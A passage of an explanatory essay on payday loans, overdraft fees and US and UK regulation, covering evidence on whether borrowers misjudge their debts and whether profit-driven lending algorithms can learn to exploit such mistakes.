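But studying only the borrowers who ended up owing for a long time can make accurate forecasts look too optimistic. Imagine ten borrowers who each have a one in ten chance of owing for ten months and otherwise owe for one. If they know these odds, each expects to owe for 1.9 months on average. If one of them is unlucky, the group's average is 1.9 months, as expected, but she owes for about eight months longer than she expected. Allcott and colleagues avoid this problem by sorting borrowers by their past loans, which were known before the outcome.

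A different weakness of Mann's 60 percent figure, as Allcott and colleagues point out, is that Mann did not test whether borrowers were too optimistic on average. The other 40 percent's errors might largely cancel out if some overestimated how long they would owe and others underestimated it, but if nearly all of them underestimated it, the survey would be evidence of widespread naivety.

### How the evidence became a rule, and then didn't

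The CFPB knew much more about what borrowers did than about what they expected. Its 2014 research drew on over 12 million storefront loans made in 30 states in 2011 and 2012. In 36 percent of cases, someone who started borrowing repaid the first loan and did not take another within 14 days. In 15 percent of cases, she took at least ten loans in a row. Those long runs contained half of all loans, and since the CFPB treats fees as proportional to the number of loans, they also brought in about half of the fees.

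Few borrowers paid down their debt gradually. In more than 80 percent of runs of two or more loans, the last loan was at least as big as the first. The CFPB found that over a year, 15 percent of borrowers repaid every loan on time without borrowing again within 14 days, 64 percent renewed at least once, and the rest defaulted at some point.

In October 2017 the CFPB issued a rule that made it an unfair and abusive practice to give someone a payday loan without reasonably checking that they could repay it. Lenders could skip the check for a short series of loans that started at $500 or less and got smaller each time. The CFPB's announcement said that borrowers renewed nearly one in four initial loans nine times or more. That is higher than the 15 percent in the earlier research, probably because the newer figure allowed a month between loans instead of 14 days.

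The CFPB expected this to cut the number of payday loans by 55 to 62 percent and lenders' revenue from them by 71 to 76 percent. Yet it expected only about 6 percent of existing borrowers to be unable to start a new loan. Limits on repeat borrowing would have caused most of the lost revenue, and the cap on loan size would have caused the rest.

But the CFPB needed to show more than long runs of borrowing to justify the rule. Under US law, a practice is unfair only if it causes substantial harm that consumers can't reasonably avoid, and someone who foresees the harm may be able to avoid it. The CFPB therefore had to show that borrowers did not foresee it. Its main evidence was Mann's survey, particularly the results for people who borrowed for a long time, even though Mann himself concluded that most people predicted well how long they would owe.

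In 2020 the CFPB revoked this part of the rule, before lenders had ever had to comply with it. One reason was its new legal view that a borrower needs to know only that many people have trouble repaying and what may happen to them if they do. She doesn't need to be able to predict how long she herself will owe. Under this view, a borrower can make the kind of forecasting error discussed here and still count as able to protect herself.

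The CFPB's other reason was that Mann's survey was too limited to support a rule with such large effects. The argument had rested on about 410 people at one lender, of whom 156 borrowed for a long time and 254 had not answered the question. Consumer groups replied that the five states surveyed accounted for about 27 percent of all payday fees. They also noted that renewal rates were almost the same in states with very different rules, so there was little reason to think the surveyed borrowers were unusual. The CFPB answered that similar renewal rates did not prove that borrowers in other states understood their loans equally well.

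Even so, the CFPB accepted that some people who borrowed for a long time may have misjudged how long they would owe. It revoked the claim that borrowers don't understand the risks. It had also proposed to declare that they do, but dropped that finding as unnecessary. The CFPB's *Consumer Financial Protection Bureau Issues Final Rule on Small Dollar Lending* confirmed that it kept the part of the rule on payments, which limits how often a lender can keep trying to take money from a borrower's account.

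### Mistake, impatience or need

Eight payday loans in a row can involve exploitation only if the borrower misjudged how long she would owe, and the lender's records seldom show whether she did. If she foresaw all eight, she may have known that she would keep putting off repayment, or her wages may not have covered her bills. In the second case, she would have borrowed just as much even if she were perfectly patient.

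Need is clearly common among payday borrowers. In Pew Charitable Trusts' *How Borrowers Choose and Repay Payday Loans*, 58 percent had trouble meeting their monthly expenses at least half the time. There is also evidence that need isn't the only reason they borrow again. Some states' laws give certain borrowers an extra pay cycle to repay their first loan at no extra charge, which should help those who borrow again because they need time to find the money. *Time to Repay or Time to Delay?* (Carter, Liu and colleagues, 2020) found that borrowers given the extra time behaved much like everyone else, just a few weeks later. That fits present bias, though it doesn't show whether borrowers foresaw the delay. The same pattern could appear if their wages fell short every month, since a few more weeks would not make much difference.

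Consumer groups made a more ambitious argument to the CFPB. They said that people who pay to renew a loan many times and then default would have defaulted at the start, and saved the fees, if they had known how it would end. Skiba and Tobacman (2018) used similar reasoning to estimate how naive borrowers are. But Heidhues and Strack (2019), whom Allcott and colleagues cite, showed that the timing of renewals and defaults can't establish whether borrowers are naive without further assumptions. A patient, well-informed borrower might keep renewing in the hope of an unusually good paycheck and default when it doesn't come.

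A profit model that learns only from loans and repayments would also give the same score to a mistaken borrower, an impatient one and one who was short of money if they all paid the same fees. But lenders also know how many loans a customer has had, and in Indiana that helped show who was making a mistake. Newcomers' mistakes also seem to affect what they borrow, since first-time borrowers took fewer loans when Bertrand and Morse (2011) told them about the fees and the odds of borrowing again. A lender that used a profit model to find new customers likely to borrow many times could end up with many who did not expect to, without measuring what they expected.

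There is less evidence on whether users of cash-advance apps foresee how long they will owe. The average of 27 advances a year through employers, mentioned earlier, doesn't show how many workers expected to take. The 2017 rule excluded certain wage advances and no-cost advances, according to the Center for Responsible Lending's *CFPB Final Payday Loan Rule* (2017). There is some reason to expect app users to make more mistakes than payday borrowers. Allcott and colleagues suggest that payday borrowers learn because a lot of money is at stake and the consequences are obvious, but neither seems true of a $3 transfer fee.

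## What have regulators found about overdraft fees?

A customer who overdraws her bank account may not find out until the fee appears, whereas a payday borrower knows when she is taking out a loan. The number of overdraft fees a customer pays also depends partly on how the bank processes her payments.

### The order of payments

Most banks process the day's payments in a batch overnight. Suppose a customer starts with $150, makes five card purchases of $8 to $25, and pays a $140 bill. The six payments come to $220, so she is $70 short in any order. The bank covers them all and charges $35 for each payment that takes the account below zero or finds it already there. Leaving the fees themselves out of the balance, the night goes like this:

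| Smallest first | Balance after | Fee | Largest first | Balance after | Fee |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $8 | $142 | none | $140 | $10 | none |
| $12 | $130 | none | $25 | −$15 | $35 |
| $15 | $115 | none | $20 | −$35 | $35 |
| $20 | $95 | none | $15 | −$50 | $35 |
| $25 | $70 | none | $12 | −$62 | $35 |
| $140 | −$70 | $35 | $8 | −$70 | $35 |
| **Total** | | **$35** | | | **$175** |

The bank collects five times as much by posting the largest payment first, without raising its price or covering a bigger shortfall. This order might help her if the bank were going to refuse some of the payments, because it would make sure the big bill went through, but here the bank pays all six either way.

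In April 2001, Wells Fargo began posting debit-card purchases in California from largest to smallest instead of smallest to largest. Customers sued, and the Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, described the facts in *Gutierrez v. Wells Fargo Bank, NA* (2012). One customer had paid $143 in fees for overdrawing by $49, and another had paid $506 for overdrawing by $120. After a trial in 2010, the judge found that the bank's only reason for the switch was to maximize the number of overdrafts, and that it had led customers to expect their purchases to post in the order they made them. He ordered the bank to stop the practice and repay $203 million.

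The Ninth Circuit threw out both orders. It held that a national bank's posting order is a pricing decision that federal law allows, so California could not forbid it as unfair or require the bank to disclose it, but could still act against misleading statements. In May 2013 the trial court reinstated the $203 million along with a ban on such statements, according to the law firm Orrick (2013). An appeals court upheld that judgment in 2014, according to *Wells Fargo Overdraft Fees*, a page by the customers' lawyers, Lieff Cabraser. So Wells Fargo lost because of what it had told customers about its posting order. A bank that said nothing misleading could have used the same order and profited from customers who never thought about it.

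Lawsuits made some other banks stop posting the largest payments first. *In the Red* (Di Maggio, Ma and Williams, 2025) used credit records to show that low-income people then borrowed less from payday lenders, spent more, and gained access to cheaper loans. Customers could still overdraw after the change, so this suggests that the extra fees from the old posting order had harmed them without giving them much in return. The study doesn't show how many of those fees customers had foreseen.

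### Who pays, and for what

In a sample of about two million accounts at several large banks in 2011 and 2012, the CFPB found that 70 percent had no overdrafts in a year. The 8.3 percent with more than ten paid 73.7 percent of all overdraft fees, an average of about $380 each. A later CFPB analysis, which also counted payments that banks had refused for lack of funds, found that 9 percent of accounts paid 79 percent of the fees.

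Customers who overdraw more than ten times a year presumably know that the fee exists. They may still misjudge how often they will pay it, but bank records don't show what they expected. Most customers who overdrew this often had little money to spare. The CFPB sorted them into six groups. Five of the groups, which held about 89 percent of these customers, each had a median daily balance below $440. The remaining group had median deposits of $7,828 a month and a median balance of $1,403. Inattention seems a more likely explanation for that group, although its members may also have had bigger bills.

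The median debit-card purchase that led to an overdraft fee was $24, and more than half of customers who overdrew had a positive balance again within three days. The CFPB (2014) pointed out that borrowing $24 for three days and paying the median fee of $34 works out to an APR of about 17,000 percent. Some customers might pay that to avoid having a card declined, but it is hard to believe that most would if they knew at the time that the purchase would cost them $58, including the fee.

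### Asking for consent

Since 2010, US banks have needed a customer's consent before charging overdraft fees on ATM withdrawals and one-off debit-card purchases. If the customer hasn't opted in, the bank will usually decline a transaction that would overdraw the account, generally without a fee. The rule doesn't cover checks or automatic bill payments.

About 14 percent of accounts in the CFPB's sample had opted in to overdraft coverage. These accounts averaged about $259 a year in fees for overdrafts and refused payments, compared with $36 for the rest. The CFPB warned that opting in may not have caused the difference, because people who expect to overdraw have more reason to opt in.

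Two other comparisons give a better estimate of the effect of opting in. The first compares the heaviest overdrafters' fees before and after the rule. In a study of large banks' overdraft programs, the CFPB (2013) found that these customers' fees fell in the second half of 2010 whether or not they opted in, but fell by $347 more among those who didn't. The second compares frequent overdrafters who had opted in with those who hadn't. The median customer who had opted in had only four more overdrafts a year than the median customer who hadn't, but paid 13 more fees. At $34 each, those fees come to $442 a year.

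Customers' choices don't show clearly whether they wanted overdraft coverage. Among people with more than ten overdrafts or refused payments in the first half of 2010, about 45 percent opted in, three times the overall rate. These customers knew the fees well, so many of them may have valued the coverage, but more than half of the group did not opt in. Among accounts opened in 2011, the share that opted in ranged from under 10 percent at some banks to over 40 percent at others. Differences in the banks' customers and in how the banks asked may each explain part of that range.

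### Limits that customers can't see

A bank also has to decide how far each customer can overdraw. Managers used to decide this one check at a time. Card payments need an answer within seconds, so banks automated the decision.

Some banks gave every customer the same overdraft limit. Many large banks used what the CFPB calls dynamic limits, which differ between customers and change over time. They set these limits using formulas based on factors such as how long the customer had held the account, her average balance, her deposits and her history of overdrafts. The banks were trying to manage the risk of not getting repaid, the revenue from overdrafts and the chance of losing the customer, and they periodically reviewed and adjusted the formulas. None of the banks in the study that used dynamic limits told customers what their limits were.

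A customer's overdraft limit affects how many fees she pays. If she has opted in to overdraft coverage for card purchases, a higher limit means the bank approves more purchases that she doesn't have the money for. Suppose a bank raises her limit from $100 to $500, and she overdraws ten more times a year at $34 each. The bank collects an extra $340. If there is a 10 percent chance that she abandons the account owing the additional $400, the bank should expect to lose $40, so raising the limit is worth $300 a year. That figure is the same whether she overdraws on purpose or loses track of her balance.

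Losses were also small compared with the fees. In 2011, the banks in the study wrote off unpaid balances equal to 14.4 percent of their overdraft fees. The CFPB did not find that any bank had tried to identify customers who misjudge their balances. But a formula that gives weight to overdraft revenue might still favor such customers if they repay.

### Fees on purchases the balance had covered

Navy Federal, the largest US credit union, serves people with ties to the armed forces. It charged $20 for an overdraft, and it checked a customer's balance both when she paid with her card and when the shop sent the payment for settlement, usually one to three days later. She could have enough money at the first check but not at the second.

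The CFPB's *Consent Order* (2024) gives the example of a customer with $100 in her account who spends $50 in one shop and then $120 in another. She should expect one fee, for the second purchase. But if the second shop submits its charge on an earlier day than the first, that charge overdraws the account, and the account is already below zero when the $50 charge arrives. She then pays $40 in fees instead of $20, and she had no way of knowing which shop would submit its charge first.

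Navy Federal's overdraft fees averaged $236 million a year from 2017 to 2020. Nearly 20 percent of that came from fees on purchases that the customer's balance had covered when they were made. Its disclosures had warned since 2018 that an approved purchase could still lead to an overdraft, but the CFPB concluded that customers could not reasonably avoid these fees because they neither understood nor controlled the process. One employee had described the fees internally as "a huge pain point with members." The CFPB found that Navy Federal knew customers were unlikely to understand how it assessed fees and kept charging them. It did not find that the process had been designed to produce more fees, whereas the trial judge in the Wells Fargo case did make that finding about Wells Fargo.

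Navy Federal began refunding new fees of this kind in January 2023. In November 2024 the CFPB put the harm from earlier fees at $80.2 million and ordered refunds. The refunds totaled at least $80.7 million because the order also covered a smaller problem, in which incoming transfers from services such as Zelle appeared in customers' balances before customers could safely spend the money. Navy Federal also agreed to pay a $15 million penalty, without admitting or denying the findings.

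On July 1, 2025, the CFPB canceled its consent order with Navy Federal, including the duty to pay refunds. The CFPB's *Order Terminating the Consent Order* (2025) gives no reason. Two CFPB employees said Navy Federal had asked for the release, according to National Mortgage News' *CFPB drops Navy Federal's $95 million overdraft settlement*.

### A $5 option that never took effect

In 2024 the CFPB issued a rule for banks and credit unions with more than $10 billion in assets. The rule allowed them to charge up to $5 for an overdraft, which the CFPB estimated would cover most banks' costs, or a higher fee if their own costs and losses justified it. A bank that wanted to profit from overdrafts would have to treat them like other loans, with a stated interest rate and regular statements.

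The CFPB expected the rule to save customers up to $5 billion a year in overdraft fees, or $225 per household that pays them. The estimate doesn't account for anything banks might have added to other charges or cut from joining bonuses in response, as Gabaix and Laibson's model would predict.

The rule was due to start in October 2025, but Congress voted to repeal it and President Trump signed the repeal that May. Fees have risen since. *US bank overdraft fees jump 9% to four-year high, data shows* (Gandel and Gillison, 2026) reports that banks collected $1.6 billion in the third quarter of 2026, as Reuters calculated. That was 23 percent more than in the second quarter of 2025, the first full quarter of Trump's second term. Fees had hit a record low in the first quarter of 2025. The 2026 figure is still far below the peak in 2019, when banks reported $11.97 billion for the year, according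 to the CFPB, or about $3 billion a quarter. The 2019 figure includes fees for refused payments.

Banks differ widely in how much they charge and how fast their fee income is growing:

| Bank | Overdraft fees in the third quarter of 2026 | Change since the first quarter of 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| JPMorgan Chase | $590 million together with Wells Fargo | up 32% |
| Wells Fargo | $590 million together with JPMorgan Chase | up 17% |
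| Bank of America | $55 million | up 49% |
| First-Citizens | not reported | up 200% |
| Citi | none, since it dropped the fee in 2022 | none |

Some economists think the rise is a sign that households are running short of money, since real wages have been falling since April 2026. A consumer advocate linked it instead to the CFPB's retreat from supervision. Fee totals alone can't show which explanation is right, because they rise both when customers overdraw more and when banks charge more readily. But financial strain would affect every bank's customers, so it alone seems unlikely to explain why fees tripled at First-Citizens but rose by only a sixth at Wells Fargo.

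### Interest instead of fees

From April 2020, the UK's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) banned fixed fees for borrowing through an overdraft and made banks charge a single annual interest rate. It also required banks to identify customers who overdraw repeatedly and help them cut down.

Interest charges depend on how much a customer borrows and for how long. The customer in the earlier example ends the day $70 short whichever payment the bank posts first, so the bank would gain nothing by changing the order. At 40 percent a year, she would pay about 23 cents for three days. But someone who borrows a lot for a long time can pay more with interest than with a flat fee. A customer who owes £2,000 for a month would pay £30 under a flat fee of £1 a day, but about £66 at 40 percent.

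The FCA's *An evaluation of our 2019 overdrafts intervention* (2023) found that the reform had saved customers about £1 billion. The pricing rules accounted for just over £500 million of that, and the measures on repeated use for up to £486 million, according to Retail Banker International's *FCA overdraft regulations help UK consumers save almost 1bn*. People in the most deprived 30 percent of areas saved £153 million in 2021.

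Costs rose for some customers, as the BBC's *Overdraft changes saved borrowers £1bn, says watchdog* reported, but fell for those who had been going overdrawn without the bank's permission, which used to cost much more. The pricing rules saved customers a modest £17.40 each on average in 2021. The FCA was also judging its own policy. The pandemic disrupted household spending just as the pricing rules began, which makes their effect harder to isolate.

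### Are overdrafts worth the price to customers?

Banks argue that overdrafts are a form of short-term credit that customers value, and the CFPB's own data offers some support for this. Frequent overdrafters have lower credit scores than other customers and are less likely to have a credit card, so an overdraft may be one of the few ways they can borrow. Several banks also told the CFPB that many people overdraw even though they check their balances often, and that alerts don't always change this.

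Whether the fee is reasonable depends on what it covers. A $34 fee to cover a $200 bill is about the same as the $30 a typical payday lender would charge, at $15 per $100, and the coverage may prevent a late charge or a missed rent payment. On a $24 purchase, the same fee is more than nine times the $3.60 charge for borrowing $24 at the payday rate.

The industry says that customers now mostly use overdrafts for larger payments. Curinos, a consultancy that works with banks, reports in *Competition Drives Overdraft Disruption* (2021) that the average purchase that triggers a fee rose from $50 to almost $200. The average could have risen because customers are choosing more carefully when to overdraw, but it would also rise if banks stopped charging for small overdrafts, as many have. Suppose a customer is charged a fee for overdrawing on each of five $20 purchases and a $300 bill. The average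 is $67. If the bank waives the fee on the small purchases, the average rises to $300, even though she hasn't changed her behavior.

Overdraft fees also help pay for free accounts. Fees for overdrafts and refused payments averaged $5.21 a month across all accounts in the CFPB's sample. A bank that gave up these fees would need to charge each customer about $63 a year to replace the money. Most customers would be worse off, while those who overdraw most would save hundreds of dollars.

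Banks also say that competition was already bringing fees down. Consumer Bankers Association's *CBA Statement On New CFPB Research Examining Overdraft Fees* says that fees per US adult have fallen 77 percent since 2008. It adds that firms with customer-friendly overdrafts or alternatives to them improved their account acquisition by 40 percent from 2017, while other banks' fell by almost 30 percent. If cheaper overdrafts caused that difference, Gabaix and Laibson's model underestimates an honest bank's ability to win customers. But those firms may have attracted people for other reasons, such as better apps. Regulators also contributed to the fall in fees. Bank of America cut its fee from $35 to $10 in 2022, after the CFPB had criticized how big banks charged for overdrafts.

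## Can a lending model learn to exploit mistakes without being told to?

When banks set overdraft limits by formula, their staff chose which facts about a customer to use. A lender that uses machine learning instead chooses an objective and a set of records, and training finds the patterns. If the objective is profit, and customers who misjudge their borrowing tend to pay more, the model can learn to match those customers with the offers they misjudge most.

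### From past customers to the next offer

Lenders were modeling profit long before the recent advances in machine learning. *Calculating optimal limits for transacting credit card customers* (2015) describes card managers who regularly worked out which customers were most likely to accept a higher limit or a new interest rate, or which would be most profitable if they did.

To build such a model, a lender needs a definition of profit and records of what it knew about past customers, what it offered them and what they later paid. Niu, Su and Yang (2026), in *Structural Fine-Tuning under Economic Restrictions*, simulate a card issuer whose annual profit is the interest customers pay plus a share of their purchases, minus funding costs, servicing costs and credit losses. This measure counts interest as income whether or not the customer expected to pay it.

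The simulated issuer uses one model to predict each customer's risk of falling seriously behind on payments. A second model predicts the profit from each customer at their current limit and at a limit 25 percent higher, and the issuer picks the limit with the higher predicted profit. The second model learns from customers who received higher limits at random. Ordinary records could bias its predictions, because lenders give high limits to people they already trust, who would probably have repaid well anyway.

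Better risk predictions don't always bring more profit. When a new program in the simulation started paying some borrowers' medical bills, the issuer had to update its risk model using only 1,000 recent borrowers. One way of updating it raised the typical error from 8.2 to 8.9 percentage points but cut the issuer's missed profit from $3.55 to $3.21 per customer a year, so a lender that judged its models by profit would have preferred the less accurate one.

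*Multi-Treatment-DML* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes software that researchers at Didi, the Chinese ride-hailing company, built for a personal-loan platform with over two million users. The software predicts how much each user would be worth to the lender over the next three months under different combinations of credit limit, interest rate and repayment period. The prediction accounts for how much the user would borrow and how much of that the lender would lose. The software then sends the user the offer it predicts will be worth most to the lender. It sends some users a different offer and uses their behavior in the next round of training. In live tests, the software earned 10 percent more profit than the platform's previous strategy.

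Zhao and colleagues could not rely on random trials to train the model, because lending at random is risky and repayments take a long time to observe, so they used a statistical correction instead. Suppose customers with a certain record usually get a limit of $5,000 and borrow $2,000. If one of them got $6,000 and borrowed $2,300, $1,000 more credit went with $300 more debt. The average of many such differences shows how borrowing responds to the limit, as long as the lender's records include everything that influenced both the limit and the borrowing.

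The software may have achieved the 10 percent gain by lending more to reliable customers who wanted larger loans, avoiding more bad debts, or finding people who borrowed for longer than they planned. Zhao and colleagues did not measure what customers expected, so their results are compatible with any mixture of these.

Some lending models have no profit objective. *Automating Credit Card Limit Adjustments Using Machine Learning* (2025) describes a Venezuelan bank that wanted to automate decisions its committees had made by hand, and evaluates the model by how well it agrees with the committees. Such a model can copy the committees' bad habits, but it is unlikely to discover a profitable customer mistake that they never noticed.

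### Two borrowers with the same risk

Suppose two people each want to borrow $1,000, and each has a 5 percent chance of never repaying it, whichever loan they take. The lender's expected loss on each borrower is $50. The lender offers everyone a flat loan, which earns $150 in charges, and offers a loan with a low introductory rate by invitation only. The first borrower would repay the introductory loan on time and pay $20 in charges. The second expects to do the same, but would repay late and pay $290.

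The lender's profit after the expected loss would be:

| Borrower | Flat loan | Introductory rate |
|---|---|---|
| Repays on time | $100 | −$30 |
| Expects to repay on time but doesn't | $100 | $240 |

A profit model trained on enough similar customers would give the first borrower the flat loan and offer the second the introductory rate. The second borrower accepts because she expects to pay $20 instead of $150. The lender earns $240 from her instead of $100. The extra $140 is what her mistake costs her, since with a correct forecast she would have taken the flat loan and paid $150 instead of $290.

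A model that predicts default would give these two borrowers the same score, so a lender that used only that model would have no reason to treat them differently. Comparing pairs of customers with equal risk is therefore a natural first step for an auditor.

The lender's records can help identify naive customers even if nobody has labeled them. A borrower who knows that she repays slowly will tend to refuse the introductory loan, because the flat loan is cheaper for her. The slow repayers who accept it will therefore include many who didn't expect the cost. A model that learns which customers accept the introductory loan and then pay $290 is learning partly who repays slowly and partly who wrongly predicts their own repayment.

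As with payday loans, though, some people understand what they are agreeing to when they borrow. A borrower who is between jobs might expect to pay the full $290 and still want low payments for the first few months, and the model would treat her like the borrower who misjudged.

The predictions don't have to be very good, because on these figures the lender does better with an invitation than with the flat loan whenever the chance of late repayment is above 48 percent. If 60 percent of the people it invites repay late, the lender gains an average of $32 per invitation, even though the other 40 percent get a bargain. The economists Hong Ru and Antoinette Schoar have looked for this kind of targeting in real card offers, though people may have designed those offers deliberately.

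### Why pricing software doesn't need to recognize a mistake

The lender in this example saw what each borrower eventually paid, but some pricing software has data only on whether each customer accepts. One common type, the bandit algorithm (named after slot machines, or "one-armed bandits"), tries different prices, records who accepts, and gradually shifts toward the prices that earn the most while still testing others.

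*SALE* (2026) tests algorithms of this kind on 208,084 car-loan applications. The price of each loan is the present value of the repayments minus the amount borrowed. Real customers could not respond to the new prices, so the test uses simulated customers, who each accept any price up to the most they are willing to pay. The algorithms have to use these yes-or-no answers to learn how that maximum varies with customers' characteristics.

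The most a customer is willing to pay depends on what she believes as well as what she wants. In *Algorithmic Price Discrimination*, Bar-Gill (2019) gives the example of a credit card with a $50 annual fee and a $25 charge for each late payment. The card is worth $60 a year to a customer who will pay late twice, so it will cost her $100. But she expects never to pay late, so she takes the card thinking it will cost $50 and ends up $40 worse off.

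Suppose a bandit algorithm now varies the annual fee. She will accept any fee up to $60, and at $60 she pays $110 in total for something worth $60 to her. Another customer values the card at $110 and correctly expects two late charges, and so also accepts any fee up to $60. Both customers respond identically to every fee and later pay the same late charges. The algorithm sets the same price for both, even though all of the lender's profit from the first customer is exploitation and none of its profit from the second is.

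Bar-Gill argues that sellers can target mistakes without being able to separate them from preferences. A seller that charges each customer the most she will pay leaves her with no gain if she understands what she is buying, and with a loss if she overestimates its value or underestimates its price. These mistakes can also waste resources, because people buy things that are worth less to them than they cost to provide.

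Mistakes could make customers too cautious as well as too eager. Bar-Gill expects mistakes to raise demand more often than they lower it, because sellers design products and prices to encourage the kind that raise it. He also notes that lenders can use the same data to predict what each borrower will cost them, so reliable borrowers no longer have to pay for other people's defaults.

### Offers that pay off later

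A lender earns most of its money from a loan after the customer accepts it. *Offline Deep Reinforcement Learning for Dynamic Pricing of Consumer Credit* (2022) points out that this income depends on whether the customer fails to repay or repays early, among other things. Reinforcement learning suits this problem because it trains a system to choose the series of actions with the highest total reward over time. "Offline" means that the system learns from past records without experimenting on live customers. *Reinforcement Learning in Credit Scoring and Underwriting* (2022) uses a similar approach to combine scoring an applicant with deciding whether to lend to her, which lenders usually do separately.

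A system that counts future income can learn to accept a small loss now for a larger gain later. Two examples are a low introductory rate followed by a high ordinary rate, and a small credit limit that the issuer raises once the customer begins to carry debt.

Card issuers already manage credit limits in a way that "closely resembles" reinforcement learning, according to *Automated Credit Limit Increases and Consumer Welfare* (Bord, Kovacs and Moran, 2025). Many issuers follow a rule for raising limits, sometimes depart from it to see what happens, and adjust it according to the resulting profit. Bord and colleagues studied the results of the issuers' algorithms in account records from 26 large banks that together held more than 70 percent of US card balances, but did not see the algorithms themselves.

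More than 12 percent of the cards had their limit raised each year, and in recent years banks initiated 75 to 80 percent of these increases. Accounts that had recently carried debt from one month to the next were 1.5 to 2 times as likely as other accounts to get a bank-initiated increase. Increases that customers had requested were almost equally common in the two groups. This is some evidence that banks were not simply responding to demand from people in debt, although the figures exclude any requests that banks refused.

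After a credit limit increase, customers' debt grew until they were using about the same share of their limit as before. This happened even in accounts that had not been close to the old limit, where a shortage of credit is less likely to explain the growth. Bord and colleagues consider the pattern consistent with self-control problems.

They then built a model of households with and without self-control problems. The card company in the model can't see which kind of household a customer is, and raises credit limits according to the patterns in the banks' data. Most of the increases still go to households with self-control problems, because those households are more likely to carry debt. A lender can therefore find people with a particular weakness by pursuing profit, even if it can't measure that weakness.

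This is still not quite a model of learned exploitation. In its main version, households know they have trouble with self-control, so the lender's profit does not come from households misjudging their own future behavior.

Bord and colleagues also found that banks whose annual reports mentioned machine learning or artificial intelligence more often had a larger share of card debt that depended on limit increases. Such mentions are a crude measure, since a bank can discuss the technology without using it to set limits.

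### Can transactions reveal who is naive?

A profit model can separate naive customers from sophisticated ones only if their records differ. Kuchler and Pagel showed that the records can differ by using spending after payday to measure users' impatience and their awareness of it. Their method needs only dated purchases, paychecks and account balances, which a bank has for any customer who deposits their wages there.

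Other habits can look like impatience. A couple who go out for dinner every second Friday might happen to get paid on the same day. Kuchler and Pagel also had to allow for people who spend after payday because they had run out of money and credit. Recent spending itself also changes how much a customer has left, so Kuchler and Pagel used regular bills such as rent to predict the customer's balance.

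The method classified users from their spending alone, so their repayment plans could be used to check it. One group's plans predicted its repayments better than the other's did, which would be hard to explain if the method had measured only a taste for restaurants. Kuchler and Pagel argue that none of the alternative explanations they considered, including lost income and poor financial knowledge, accounts for both patterns.

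Once Kuchler and Pagel accounted for a user's plan, her income and starting debt did not significantly help predict how much she would repay. A lender with a budgeting tool in its app could collect the same kind of information by asking customers to set a payoff date. Each missed date would record a wrong forecast. The lender could use that record to send a reminder, or feed it into a profit model that selects who gets the next introductory offer.

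A lender could train a model to predict interest and fees from raw transactions, and would be unlikely to copy Kuchler and Pagel's procedure step by step. If customers whose spending jumps after payday tend to pay more interest on a certain card, the model can learn this pattern without any theory of impatience. Simpler signals may work too, such as the number of recent loans, which set apart the over-optimistic newcomers in Indiana.

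It is less clear how well this would work for individual customers. Kuchler and Pagel had only 21 regular pay cycles per user on average, and they did not test whether a lender could use their classification to increase its profit.

### What changes when firms can tell customers apart

*Naïveté-based discrimination* means making different offers to customers according to how likely they are to be naive. *Naïveté-Based Discrimination* (Heidhues and Kőszegi, 2017) compares it with ordinary price discrimination, in which firms respond to what customers want.

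In their example, some customers overdraw much more than others. Suppose first that the heavy users do so because they value the convenience. A bank with no competitors that can identify these customers will drop their overdraft fee to zero and charge them $11 for the account, compared with $5 for everyone else. They are willing to pay because they know how much they will use the overdraft. The bank takes the benefit through the account charge, but nobody avoids a useful overdraft because of the fee.

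Now suppose the heavy users overdraw by accident, perhaps because they mistime their bills. They won't pay extra for an account with free overdrafts, because they don't expect to overdraw. The bank can profit from their mistakes only through the overdraft fee, so once it can identify these customers, it raises their fee.

Competition does not prevent this. Suppose half the customers are naive and banks only break even. All customers expect to overdraw by $2 if it is free, and by less as the fee rises, down to nothing at a fee of $2 per dollar. Naive customers accidentally overdraw by $2 more than they expect and get no benefit from it. Heidhues and Kőszegi's formulas then give these results:

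| | Same account for everyone | Separate account for naive customers | Separate account for sophisticated customers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fee per dollar overdrawn | $1 | $2 | $0 |
| Joining bonus | $2 | $4 | $0 |
| Net value to a naive customer | $3.50 | $3.00 | n/a |
| Net value to a sophisticated customer | $5.50 | n/a | $5.00 |

Both groups end up 50 cents worse off, while the banks still break even. Naive customers get all their fees back as a bonus, but the higher fee puts them off overdrafts that would have been useful. Sophisticated customers get free overdrafts but lose the bonus that naive customers had helped to pay for.

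Separate offers don't always do harm overall. In Gabaix and Laibson's model, the waste came from sophisticated customers' effort to avoid a $200 fee. If competing banks could identify every customer perfectly, they would have no reason to charge sophisticated customers a fee worth avoiding. In the earlier illustration, where half the customers are naive, banks would compete for naive customers with a $200 bonus instead of $100. Naive customers would still pay the $200 fee, but they would break even instead of losing $100, while sophisticated customers would lose their $60 gain. This result depends on perfect identification and strong competition. A lender that faces little competition could keep much of the $200.

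Credit markets look less favorable. In Heidhues and Kőszegi's credit model, lenders lend naive borrowers more than is good for them, as in the earlier example of the $243 loan. When everyone gets the same offer, sophisticated borrowers also get too much credit. Separate offers shift the excess toward naive borrowers. Under common economic assumptions, this harms naive borrowers more than it helps sophisticated ones, because each additional dollar of excess lending does more harm than the last.

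Their comparison suggests a way to tell which kind of discrimination a bank is practicing. If heavy overdrafters valued the service, a bank could gain by advertising a discount for heavy use in return for a higher monthly charge, but this offer would not appeal to customers who overdraw by accident. Heidhues and Kőszegi therefore argued that an absence of bulk discounts fits accidental overdrafts better. They acknowledged that direct evidence of firms discriminating by naivete was limited, but thought that firms probably did so.

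### What holds a model back

Default is the most obvious limit, because a borrower who misjudges how long she will owe may also fail to repay. In the two-borrower example, the introductory loan is no longer more profitable than the flat loan once its expected loss rises from $50 to $190. Card issuers' behavior fits this. Bord and colleagues found that customers with moderate debt relative to their credit limit were the most likely to have it raised, and those with the most debt were less likely.

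A customer who feels cheated may also leave. If the introductory loan drives the second borrower away, and she would have brought in more than $140 in later profit, the lender loses by offering it. A model can learn this only if it tracks her for long enough. A model with a three-month horizon, like the Didi system's, would miss both a customer who leaves after six months and a back-interest charge due after twelve. A short horizon might therefore make some forms of exploitation more likely and others less likely.

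Data can be misleading as well as noisy, because a lender sees repayments only on loans it has made (Bouyamourn and Tolbert, 2025). In the model in *Escaping the Subprime Trap in Algorithmic Lending*, a mainstream bank overestimates how unpredictable one group's repayments are and refuses to lend to that group. The bank then never gets the data that would correct its mistake, and the group has to borrow from a more expensive lender. A profit model could get stuck in a similar way if it always sent one kind of customer the introductory loan and never observed what those customers would have paid on the flat loan. Occasional random offers reduce this problem, but they cost the lender money and can also help the model discover new customer mistakes to profit from.

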